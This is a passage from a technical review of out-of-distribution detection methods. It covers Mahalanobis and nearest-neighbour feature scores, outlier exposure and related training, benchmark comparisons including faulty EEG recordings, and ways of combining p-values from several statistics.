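Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class k as a normal distribution with its own mean μₖ and a covariance matrix C that all classes share. They estimate both from the training images. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to class k is

dₖ²(x) = (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

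and the score is the smallest of these distances. Multiplying by C⁻¹ measures each direction in units of its own variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 1, moving 10 units from the mean gives a squared distance of 1 along the first and 100 along the second.

The logarithm of the normal density for class k is

log p(h(x) | k) = −½ dₖ²(x) − ½ log det(2πC)

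The last term is the same for every input and class, so ranking inputs by their smallest distance is equivalent to ranking them by their largest class density, which makes the Mahalanobis score a likelihood test on features.

Lee and colleagues justify the normal distributions by noting that they would give class probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier's. Softmax probabilities don't imply normally distributed features, though, since many other feature distributions also produce them. Unlike the class probabilities, the distance also depends on h(x)ᵀC⁻¹h(x), a term in the expansion of dₖ² that is the same for every class and so cancels when we compute the probabilities.

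In the previous section's example, the classes follow N(−1,1) and N(1,1), and we can treat x itself as the feature. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis test flags inputs with |x| above about 2.65, which includes practically every input from N(10,1) and none from N(0, 0.05²). At the same rate, MSP flags 96% of inputs from N(0, 0.05²) and practically none from N(10,1).

Lee and colleagues also perturbed the image slightly to reduce its distance, much as ODIN perturbs it to raise the softmax score. They computed a distance at several layers of the network and took a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression on validation samples. The table shows their results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

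| Score | SVHN images flagged at a 5% false alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 87% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 55% | 0.939 |
| With perturbation | 92% | 0.983 |
| With several layers | 91% | 0.984 |
| With both | 96% | 0.991 |

The plain distance improves on MSP but not on ODIN, so the refinements account for much of the success. The refinements also need tuning. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) tuned the noise level and layer weights of Lee and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 model on other image collections. The detector missed 21% of SVHN images after tuning on OpenImages and 40% after tuning on 80 Million Tiny Images. The original figure was 4%, although the network may have been different.

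A feature likelihood can also reveal a classifier's mistakes on ordinary test images. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a mixture of normal distributions to a classifier's features without using class labels. Misclassified images tended to have less likely features. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's likelihood detected mistakes about as well as temperature-scaled softmax probabilities for one network, but less well for another. A variational autoencoder and a flow fitted to the same features did worse than the mixture.

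### Subtracting a distance that ignores the classes

In 2021 Jie Ren, who had led the work on likelihood ratios for bacteria, and other researchers proposed the relative Mahalanobis score. It uses one more normal distribution, with the mean μ₀ and covariance C₀ of all the training features regardless of class. If d₀² is the squared distance under this distribution and p₀ its density, the score is

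minₖ dₖ²(x) − d₀²(x) = −2 [maxₖ log p(h(x) | k) − log p₀(h(x))] + constant

This score is a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and a general model of the training features. The general model is the alternative hypothesis, and it is broad enough to cover all the classes and the gaps between them.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and two independent features. The first feature has mean −3 in one class and 3 in the other, and the second has mean 0 in both. All the variances within a class are 1. Across both classes, the first feature has variance 10, because the spread between the class means adds 9, while the second still has variance 1. The score is then

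(|h₁| − 3)² − h₁²/10

The relative Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the second feature. Raising that feature from 0 to 10 adds 100 to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance but leaves the relative one unchanged. Ignoring the feature removes noise if it is unrelated to whether an input is OOD. But if a camera fault changes only that feature, the relative distance will not detect it.

Li and colleagues compared the two scores with ImageNet as ID data and ImageNet-OOD as OOD data. The relative score improved detection with ResNets, but with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, it barely helped or made detection worse.

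### Nearest neighbours and a ratio between them

A nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that features follow a normal distribution. The detector divides each feature vector by its length and measures the distance r from the new vector to its k-th closest neighbour among the training vectors. Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, show that this too is an estimate of density. A ball of radius r around the new vector contains k of the n training examples, so the density there is roughly k/n divided by the ball's volume. Vectors of length one with m coordinates lie on a surface of m − 1 dimensions, which gives

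log p ≈ constant − (m − 1) log r

With 512 features, doubling r divides the estimated density by 2⁵¹¹. The ranking depends only on r, so in practice the detector does not need to calculate the density. Dividing each feature vector by its length removes information about length, so the detector cannot distinguish (3, 4) from (6, 8).

Lin and Gu point out that both the Mahalanobis and the nearest-neighbour scores estimate only the density of ID features. Each is optimal against OOD inputs whose features are spread uniformly, which is a different assumption from a uniform distribution of images but no better supported. Their alternative, FLatS, adds a second set of reference examples from a general collection. For text they use Wikipedia, and the score is

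S(x) = r_ID(x) − α r_Wiki(x)

where each r is a nearest-neighbour distance, α balances their scales, and high values are suspicious. A text is therefore suspicious when it is far from the training examples and close to ordinary Wikipedia text.

Lin and Gu's score resembles a likelihood ratio, but it isn't the ratio their density formula implies. By that formula, the log ratio is proportional to log(r_ID / r_Wiki), so the detector should divide the distances instead of subtracting them. Division and subtraction can rank texts differently. Suppose one text has a distance of 0.2 to both the training examples and Wikipedia, and another has a distance of 0.6 to the training examples and 0.8 to Wikipedia. The quotients are 1 and 0.75, which makes the first text more suspicious. With α = 0.5, the value Lin and Gu chose, the differences are 0.1 and 0.2, which makes the second more suspicious. Subtraction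 is correct only if the density falls exponentially with distance.

They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify requests to automated assistants, and treated other types of request as OOD. The table gives FPR95, so lower values are better.

| Score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | Banking77 | Snips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 19.1% | 51.2% | 56.2% | 56.2% | 45.7% |
| Energy score | 15.8% | 52.5% | 51.0% | 40.6% | 40.0% |
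| Mahalanobis | 12.3% | 1.1% | 41.5% | 13.8% | 17.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 13.5% | 0.7% | 42.0% | 13.4% | 17.4% |
| FLatS | 9.9% | 0.2% | 40.0% | 9.6% | 14.9% |

Moving from logits to feature distances reduces the average far more than adding Wikipedia does. Adding Wikipedia gives the smallest relative gain on Banking77, where both the ID and the OOD texts are questions from bank customers. Wikipedia text is a poor model of an unfamiliar banking question, so we would expect the distance to it to help little there.

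On CLINC150, subtracting the Wikipedia distance also lowered the FPR95 of every other score that Lin and Gu tried, including those based on logits. The method needs no retraining, so an engineer who later collects more relevant OOD text can swap it in for the Wikipedia text.

### Features the network never learned

If the network maps two inputs to the same feature vector, every feature score gives them the same value. More generally, if OOD and ID inputs have the same distribution of features, any score computed from those features has an AUROC of 0.5. A better density estimate can't help, and switching to the logits can't either, because the network computes them from the same features.

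This matters because training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that it doesn't need for its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Fur and a face, which dogs also have, are presumably enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck.

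When the ID and OOD feature distributions overlap only partly, the best possible feature score is the ratio of their densities. Li and colleagues estimate how well this score could perform by training an oracle, a linear classifier, on labelled ID and OOD features and testing it on new examples of both. They call one minus the oracle's AUROC an irreducible error. With ResNets and vision transformers trained on ImageNet, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from the ID data.

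The word "irreducible" is too strong for a linear oracle, which Li and colleagues describe as a proxy. If OOD features surrounded the ID features, no linear rule would separate them, but a simple distance would. The oracle's error is still useful as a rough measure of what the features lack, particularly because the oracle uses information that no real detector would have.

### Useful features among many useless ones

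A distance can also fail even when the features contain the difference. Suppose OOD inputs shift one feature by three standard deviations and leave the others unchanged. If the features are independent and normal, the squared Mahalanobis distance sums their squared standardized deviations with equal weight, so each unaffected feature contributes only noise.

| Number of features | AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance |
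|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 32 | about 0.76 |
| 512 | about 0.58 |

The shift is equally large in every row, and someone who knew which feature to watch could always get an AUROC of at least 0.97.

Li and colleagues measured this effect on real features by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to ID and OOD features together. They then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

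In practice, a detector has no OOD data to guide this choice, and the right choice can differ between OOD sets. For a small vision transformer, the 32 components chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse.

The same problem may explain conflicting results on whether the covariance matrix helps. Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance beat the Euclidean distance to the class means when they used a CIFAR-10 classifier to detect TinyImageNet. Li and colleagues found the reverse for ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD when they gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity, in the experiment described earlier. The covariance of the ID features determines how much weight each direction gets, but it can't be used to tell which directions will distinguish the OOD inputs.

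### Features from large pretrained encoders

Networks trained on more varied images should learn more of the features that a narrow classifier lacks. Li and colleagues tested this in 2025 with networks ranging from ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained with DINOv2 on internet-scale data. Larger networks did better, but the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell slowly and was still above 5% for the largest. The best of six scores, including the ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distances, performed much worse than the oracle at every network size. Choosing the best principal components recovered much of the difference, so irrelevant features remained a problem even when networks learned better ones.

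Pretraining can also make a benchmark easier by including the classes that are supposed to be new. Li and colleagues plotted MSP's AUROC against ImageNet accuracy for 54 networks. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC jumped for networks that had first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, although their accuracy was almost the same as that of comparable networks. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from that larger collection, so these networks had already seen its classes. Their results are weak evidence of how well MSP detects classes that are also missing from the pretraining data.

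### Learning a likelihood ratio from outliers

If the engineer has a set of outliers, the most direct approach is to train a second classifier to tell them from ID inputs. Let o(x) be the density of the outliers, and suppose training uses λ outliers for every ID input. The classifier outputs a probability r(x) that x is ID and pays a cross-entropy loss. If 8 of 10 training examples at some x are ID, the loss there is −8 log r − 2 log(1 − r), which is lowest at r = 0.8. In general, the best output satisfies

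r(x) / (1 − r(x)) = p(x) / (λ o(x))

So r increases with the likelihood ratio p(x)/o(x), and both rank inputs in the same order for any λ. The classifier learns the ratio without modelling either density.

Bitterwolf and colleagues use this to reinterpret density estimation. If the outliers are uniform noise, o(x) is constant and r ranks inputs by p(x), so a perfect density model is equivalent to a classifier that separates photographs from noise. They trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10, and it detected noise perfectly, as did PixelCNN++ and a variational autoencoder. On SVHN, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.07 for PixelCNN++ and 0.21 for the autoencoder. Uniform noise almost never produces a photograph, so training against it barely constrains how a model ranks one kind of photograph against another.

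They found a similar discrepancy when the outliers were noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images. The classifier reached 0.55 on SVHN, while Ren and colleagues' code for the ratio of two PixelCNN++ models gave 0.13 rather than the published 0.931.

### Three scores from two quantities

Most methods use the outliers while training the main classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, four such methods depend only on r(x) and m(x), where m(x) is the MSP of an ideal classifier for the K known classes.

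**Joint training** gives the network an extra output that estimates r, alongside its usual K logits. The two tasks share all the earlier layers.

**A background class** puts every outlier in class K + 1. The probability that an input does not belong to this class is r. The largest probability among the K known classes is r × m, because an input can belong to one of them only if it is ID.

**Outlier exposure**, which Hendrycks and other researchers proposed in 2018, keeps the K classes and trains the network to give each of them a probability of 1/K on outliers. Li and colleagues write the loss as

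average over ID inputs of CE(f(x), y) + α × average over outliers of CE(f(x), uniform)

where CE is the cross-entropy. At a given x, a share r of the training examples have ordinary labels and the rest have uniform ones. The best prediction averages the two, so the MSP becomes r × m + (1 − r)/K.

**Energy training** uses a loss that pushes the log-sum-exp of the logits above one threshold for ID inputs and below another for outliers. The energy score that minimizes this loss is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio r. The loss therefore ties the overall level of the logits to r, whereas ordinary training leaves that level undetermined (see the previous section).

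The scores treat ambiguous inputs differently. The values below are invented, with K = 10.

| Input | r | m | r × m | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Blurred animal, cat or dog or deer | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.298 |
| Unfamiliar object resembling a truck | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.297 | 0.367 |

The blurred animal is the most familiar of the three under r. It ties with the unfamiliar object under r × m, and outlier exposure ranks it as more suspicious than that object.

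Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case in which this becomes a complete failure. A classifier identifies which country issued a one-euro coin, and the outliers are poker chips. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side has m = 1/K. Outlier exposure then gives it a score of exactly 1/K, the same as a poker chip, even if the two are easy to tell apart, while the other two scores separate them.

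If the outliers in deployment come from the same distribution as the training outliers, r is optimal by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and adding m can only make the test worse. If they don't, m provides some protection that doesn't depend on which outliers were chosen for training.

### Results with OpenImages as outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods with the same network and schedule where possible, using CIFAR-10 as ID data and OpenImages as outliers. They tested on seven OOD sets not used in training. The table gives FPR95, with the average over all seven in the last column.

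| Method | Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | MSP | 47.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Separate ID-or-outlier classifier | r | 6.2% | 8.7% | 83.8% | 23.5% |
| Joint training | r | 4.7% | 0.9% | 77.5% | 19.6% |
| Joint training | r × m | 8.6% | 1.8% | 58.8% | 16.0% |
| Background class | r | 2.4% | 1.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| Background class | r × m | 7.5% | 6.3% | 55.2% | 16.5% |
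| Outlier exposure | MSP | 9.6% | 0.5% | 54.1% | 15.2% |

Training on outliers helps a lot with house numbers and faces, but hardly at all with CIFAR-100, where r alone is worse than the ordinary classifier's MSP. Outlier exposure, joint training and the background class all had FPR95 values between 18% and 20% when averaged over five combinations of ID data and training outliers, compared with 61% for an ordinary classifier, and no method was consistently the best.

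The choice of outliers mattered much more. With 80 Million Tiny Images in place of OpenImages, outlier exposure accepted only 26% of CIFAR-100 images, and joint training with r accepted 25%. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from that collection, so its pictures share their source and style. A network can't separate them from CIFAR-10 without paying attention to the content. (The collection's creators have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.)

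Bitterwolf and colleagues warn about the opposite situation, in which outliers differ from the ID images in some trivial way. If the outliers were resized differently, for example, the network can learn to recognise the resizing. It then separates the training sets perfectly but learns nothing that carries over to other OOD images.

Joint training has the practical advantage that r needs no class labels. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels, outlier exposure could use only that tenth and had an average FPR95 of 86%. Joint training used all the images to learn r and reached 30% with r × m.

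### When new outliers differ from the training outliers

The outliers define the alternative in the likelihood ratio, so choosing them poorly has the same effect as testing against the wrong Q. In an extreme test, Bitterwolf and colleagues used SVHN, a set of house-number images, as the only outliers for CIFAR-10. The jointly trained r then detected SVHN perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other OOD sets was 0.585. On photographs of classrooms it was 0.373, which means the detector usually scored a classroom as more in-distribution than a CIFAR-10 image. A correct ratio could produce this result, since a classroom looks even less like a house number than a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog does. Using r × m raised the average to 0.902, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this score, with either joint training or a background class, when the application is unknown.

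Li and colleagues show the same dependence on a small scale. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as the background class. The background class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers.

Outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, with a set of ImageNet classes as outliers, improved detection on most of the OOD sets with new classes but not on MNIST. This is probably because handwritten digits look so unlike the photographs used as outliers.

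### The cost in accuracy

Training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of images may also make it uncertain about images it should recognise. Li and colleagues compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, averaging over three training runs. They tested the classifiers on familiar classes from two other photograph collections and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, snow and heavy compression. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these covariate shifts by more than 10%.

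The ideal solution would not have this drawback, because the best prediction under outlier exposure gives class y a probability of r × p(y|x) + (1 − r)/K, which leaves the most likely class the same for any r above zero. But when r is small, that class's margin over the others almost disappears. For example, with ten classes and r = 0.01, if an ideal classifier would give the correct class 90%, the network should give it 10.8% and each of the others about 9.9%. A small error in the network's output is then enough to change the label.

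Li and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell as well. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no such loss. With outliers from OpenImages, their accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 95.2% without outlier exposure. With outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, it was slightly higher than without outlier exposure. The two groups used different networks and outliers, so the loss on ordinary images is probably not inherent to outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test accuracy under covariate shift. Joint training might avoid a loss of accuracy under covariate shift, because it estimates r with a separate output and does not push the class probabilities towards 1/K, but an experiment would be needed to confirm this.

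## Comparing and combining the statistics on shared tests

In 2019, Serrà and colleagues put the published results of competing methods into one table. They list these AUROCs for detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

| Method | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC | 1.000 | not listed | none |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.991 | not listed | class labels, validation samples |
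| Outlier exposure, classifier | 0.984 | 0.933 | class labels, outliers |
| ODIN | 0.966 | not listed | class labels, OOD images for tuning |
| Complexity-corrected likelihood S, Glow | 0.950 | 0.736 | none |
| Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio | 0.912 | not listed | OOD images for tuning |
| Outlier exposure, generative model | 0.758 | 0.685 | outliers |
| Typicality | 0.420 | not listed | batches of two images |

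WAIC, the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, scores an image by its average log-likelihood under several generative models, minus a penalty when the models disagree.

The table is a useful historical record but not a controlled comparison, because most of the numbers come from different papers, with different networks and tuning. Some methods also used class labels or outliers, which Serrà and colleagues acknowledge may give them an advantage.

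The typicality row seems to contain the wrong quantity. Nalisnick and colleagues' test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two, and 14% of MNIST batches of two when the ID data were FashionMNIST. Serrà and colleagues list 0.420 and 0.140 for these pairs, so they appear to have copied the fractions of batches flagged into a table of AUROCs. An AUROC of 0.42 would be worse than guessing, but a test that flags 42% of OOD batches at a false alarm rate of about 2% would have an AUROC of 0.70 even if the rest of its ROC curve were a straight line.

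Later work has not reproduced several of the other numbers. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, list an AUROC of 0.760 for WAIC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the older table has 1.000. They also applied the complexity correction to a diffusion model's likelihood and got 0.540, almost the same as the 0.545 for the likelihood alone. Ren and colleagues' ratio has scored 0.931, 0.193 and 0.13 on this pair in the papers discussed earlier. A published AUROC therefore depends on the model and its tuning as well as on the statistic.

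### Altered brain recordings

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (August 2026) is better controlled. The ID data are two-second segments of electroencephalograms (EEGs) from a hospital collection with more than 2,300 participants. All the classifier scores come from one network that classifies the recordings as normal or abnormal, and all the generative scores come from a continuous flow trained on the same recordings.

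The OOD inputs are copies of the test segments with a technical fault, such as a wrong sampling rate or electrodes connected in the wrong order. Each copy has the same patient and label as its original, so the fault is the only difference. The table gives AUROCs for some of the faults. The noise test, from *The Signal in the Noise*, checks whether the flow maps an input to something that looks like random noise.

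| Fault | MSP | Energy score | Likelihood | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.549 | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.754 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.517 | 0.435 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.998 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.872 |
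| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |

Likelihood and typicality swap ranks between the third row and the last. Shuffling the channels produces patterns to which the flow assigns low likelihood, which favours the one-sided test. Removing high frequencies smooths the signal and raises its likelihood above that of nearly every ordinary segment. The typicality test detects this, but the one-sided test ranks the smoothed segments as more normal than the ordinary ones.

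MSP and the energy score are close to chance on most of the faults. The energy score is better when the low frequencies are weakened, but MSP is better (0.752 against 0.621) when each channel records the difference between neighbouring electrodes.

The noise test has the best result in every row, but its developers also created the benchmark. On a second EEG collection, another method narrowly beat it on two kinds of fault. The faults are artificial, and none introduces a new disease or kind of patient. The result is strong evidence that these classifier scores miss technical faults in EEGs, but little evidence about how well they detect new classes.

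### Classifier scores on near and far shifts

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier used four sets of ID images in their November 2025 comparison of classifier scores. They grouped the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID images in the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. SVHN is in the mid group when the ID data are CIFAR-10 and in the far group when they are TinyImageNet. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts digits as far from CIFAR-10, so the meaning of "far-OOD" differs between studies.

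They ranked the scores within each test and used significance tests to find groups of scores that tie for first place. The energy score and the maximum logit, which did well on near shifts with a convolutional network, lost their lead on mid and far shifts. Scores that use the geometry of the features did better there:

- NNGuide uses an input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the training set.
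- fDBD uses the distance from the features to the boundaries between classes.
- CTM uses the similarity between the features and those typical of a class.

On a vision transformer, CTM lost much of its advantage, while GradNorm and kernel PCA reconstruction error were consistently competitive. GradNorm is based on the size of a gradient. Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features can reproduce a new input's features. Which score performs best therefore depends on the network as well as the shift.

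Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also summarise earlier benchmarks. In the first version of OpenOOD, from 2022, the best methods for CIFAR-10 were not the best for CIFAR-100. OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark of medical images, compared 24 methods on tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans. Methods that worked on natural photographs often failed on these images, and feature-based scores usually beat scores based on class probabilities.

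| Type of input | Among the best | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| EEGs with technical faults | noise test | MSP, energy score |
| EEGs without high frequencies | noise test, typicality | likelihood |
| Near shifts, convolutional network | energy score, maximum logit, NNGuide | |
| Mid and far shifts, convolutional network | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | |
| Near to far shifts, vision transformer | GradNorm, kernel PCA error | |
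| Unfamiliar medical images | feature-based scores | class probabilities |
| ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong | MSP and similar scores | noise test (on EEGs) |

### What distorts a ranking

Some OOD test sets contain ID classes, as CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet do when CIFAR-10 is the ID set. Suppose 20% of an OOD set belongs to familiar classes. A detector that separates new classes with an AUROC of 0.95 and correctly treats the familiar ones as ordinary gets

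0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

A second detector only detects that the pictures come from a different collection, and separates all of them with an AUROC of 0.90. It scores higher than the first detector, although it is worse at finding new classes. The overlap distorts FPR95 even more. A detector that flags every image from a new class and no more than 5% of ID images would still have an FPR95 of 19%, because it accepts 95% of the ID images hidden in the OOD test set.

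The same problem arises whenever an OOD set differs from the ID data in both content and appearance. House numbers are a new class for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but the images are also smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs, and the AUROC doesn't show which difference the detector used. The EEG benchmark changes only appearance, whereas most image benchmarks rely mostly on new classes. The EEG benchmark paper suggests that this helps explain why classifier scores do so much better on OpenOOD than on the EEG recordings. It also mentions that leaderboards often allow training on auxiliary OOD data.

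Tuning can have a large effect too, as when Bitterwolf and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector on other image collections. The EEG benchmark uses published settings instead of tuning on OOD data. This reflects the position of an engineer who has no OOD data, but it may put ODIN at a disadvantage, because a perturbation size chosen for pixel brightness has no obvious meaning for voltages. However, MSP and the energy score, which have no perturbation size to set, did about as badly as ODIN.

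Which detector has the higher average score can depend on which tests are included. Javid and colleagues use each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA as ID data against the other three. Over all twelve pairs, the detector DDPM-OOD averages 0.817 and the detector DiffPath averages 0.784. Without the three pairs that use SVHN as ID data, DiffPath leads by 0.802 to 0.764. Most of the difference comes from one pair, SVHN against CelebA, on which DiffPath scores 0.328.

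The size of the OOD set can also affect the metric. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier use the AUGRC, which is the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged as the threshold is lowered step by step. If OOD inputs make up a share b of the test, and the classifier makes no mistakes on ID inputs, even a perfect detector has an AUGRC of b²/2. That is 0.28 when b is 0.75 and 0.07 when b is 0.375. A higher (worse) AUGRC on one OOD set than on another may therefore only mean that the set has more images. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this problem by ranking the scores within each set.

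Two detectors with the same AUROC can detect very different shares of OOD inputs at the threshold in use. Suppose one detector's suspicion scores follow N(0,1) on ID inputs and N(2,1) on OOD inputs. A second detector scores 84% of OOD inputs above every ID input, and its scores for the rest have the same distribution as its scores for ID inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.92. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the first detects 37% of OOD inputs and the second detects 84%.

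### When OOD inputs are rare

Benchmarks often contain about as many OOD inputs as ID ones, but a deployed system may see very few. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector has 95% power and a 5% false alarm rate. Among 10,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 95 |
| ID | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. Yet the detector is excellent by the usual standard, AUROC, which is 0.99 if the scores for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are normally distributed with equal variances.

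More power would barely help, because even a detector that caught every OOD input at the same false alarm rate would be right in only 17% of its alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more. If the engineer moves the threshold of the normal detector so that it flags 1% of ID inputs, its power drops to 83%, but 46% of its alarms are correct. When OOD inputs are rare, an engineer should therefore compare detectors at low false alarm rates, which account for only a small part of the area under the ROC curve.

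### Estimating the density of several statistics

Since different statistics fail on different inputs, an obvious next step is to use more than one. Morningstar and colleagues proposed density of states estimation (DoSE) in 2021. For a flow, the EEG benchmark implements it as follows:

1. Compute three statistics for each held-out ID input: the log-likelihood, the log density of the latent point, and the log volume term. The first is the sum of the other two.
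2. For each statistic, estimate how common each value is among ID inputs. A kernel density estimate does this by placing a small bell curve on every observed value and averaging the curves.
3. For a new input, look up the estimated density of each of its three values, and add their logarithms.
4. Flag the input if the total is low.

DoSE works much like a typicality test on each statistic. Suppose the latent density and the volume term are independent on ID inputs, and we measure both in standard deviations from their means. An input with −3 for the first and +3 for the second has an average log-likelihood, so a typicality test on the log-likelihood misses it. DoSE flags it because both values are very unusual.

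DoSE can also miss unusual inputs, because it evaluates each statistic separately. Suppose instead that the two terms have a correlation of 0.9. An input with values of +1.5 and −1.5 is then extremely unusual, because the difference between them is 6.7 standard deviations from the average. But each value is ordinary on its own, and so is their sum. A joint density estimate would catch this input, but it would need more ID data as the number of statistics grew.

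On the EEGs, DoSE scored higher than typicality when the reference electrode changed (0.987 against 0.937), but no higher on the recordings without high frequencies (0.974 against 0.975). With all channels shuffled, it scored 0.748, below the plain likelihood's 0.823, so in that test adding statistics and testing both sides hurt detection more than it helped. In the twelve image comparisons of Javid and colleagues, DoSE had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.701 for typicality.

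### Combining p-values

Adding raw scores makes little sense if one varies by thousands and another by hundredths. Converting each score to a p-value puts them on the same scale, because each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 on ID inputs. Reehorst and Schniter review the classical ways to combine m p-values. The thresholds below are for two independent p-values and a false alarm rate of 5%.

- **Bonferroni's method** uses the smallest p-value and flags the input if it is at most 0.05/2 = 0.025.
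- **Simes' method** also flags the input if both p-values are at most 0.05.
- **Fisher's method** adds the logarithms of the p-values, which is equivalent to multiplying them. It flags the input if the product is at most 0.0087.
- **Stouffer's method** converts each p-value to a z-value, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. It adds the z-values, divides by √m, and flags the input if the result is at most −1.645.

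Reehorst and Schniter propose a fifth method, a generalized likelihood ratio test. Under the null hypothesis, every z-value follows N(0,1). Under the alternative, each has an unknown mean at least ε below zero. If we knew the means μ₁ to μₘ, the most powerful test by the Neyman-Pearson lemma would use the weighted sum of the z-values with weights −μ₁ to −μₘ, which gives the most weight to the scores that shift most. But the best weights depend on the means, so with more than one score no single test is the most powerful against every alternative.

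The generalized test replaces the unknown means with the values that best fit the input. A z-value below −ε contributes −z²/2 to the total, and any other z-value contributes εz + ε²/2, which is close to zero when ε is small. The test flags inputs with low totals. With ε = 0 and two independent scores, a threshold of about −2.12 on the total gives a 5% false alarm rate.

| p-values | Bonferroni | Simes | Fisher | Stouffer | Generalized ratio |
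|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 and 0.80 | flag | flag | accept | accept | flag |
| 0.07 and 0.07 | accept | accept | flag | flag | flag |
| 0.001 and 0.999 | flag | flag | flag | accept | flag |

Bonferroni's method works well when one statistic gives an input a very small p-value, while Fisher's and Stouffer's work well when all the statistics give it a moderately small one. The last row shows the danger of a plain sum when a score can reverse. An image of a house number might get a p-value of 0.999 from the likelihood test because its likelihood is so high, and in Stouffer's method this exactly cancels a p-value of 0.001 from a better statistic.

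Reehorst and Schniter report that their test beat the other four in their application, which combined the scores of a network trained without labels on pairs of altered images. They also found that a positive ε tended to work better than zero.

Most of these thresholds assume that the statistics are independent, but scores from the same network rarely are. In the extreme case where the two p-values are always equal, Fisher's method flags every input with a p-value below 0.093, so its false alarm rate is 9.3% instead of 5%. Bonferroni's method keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% however the statistics depend on each other. The other methods can be corrected by treating the combined value as a new statistic and setting its threshold on held-out ID inputs.

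With 999 held-out inputs and a nominal rate of 5%, the actual false alarm rate varies between held-out sets with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Reehorst and Schniter choose a stricter nominal rate so that the actual rate stays within the limit with high probability. In this example, being 95% sure that the actual rate is at most 5% requires a nominal rate of about 3.9%.

### When another statistic helps

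Suppose two suspicion scores, A and B, are independent and follow N(0,1) on ID inputs, and OOD inputs can only shift their means. The table gives the power of each score alone, their sum, and Bonferroni's method at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Effect of the OOD inputs | A alone | B alone | Sum | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rises by 2, B stays the same | 64% | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| B rises by 2, A stays the same | 5% | 64% | 41% | 53% |
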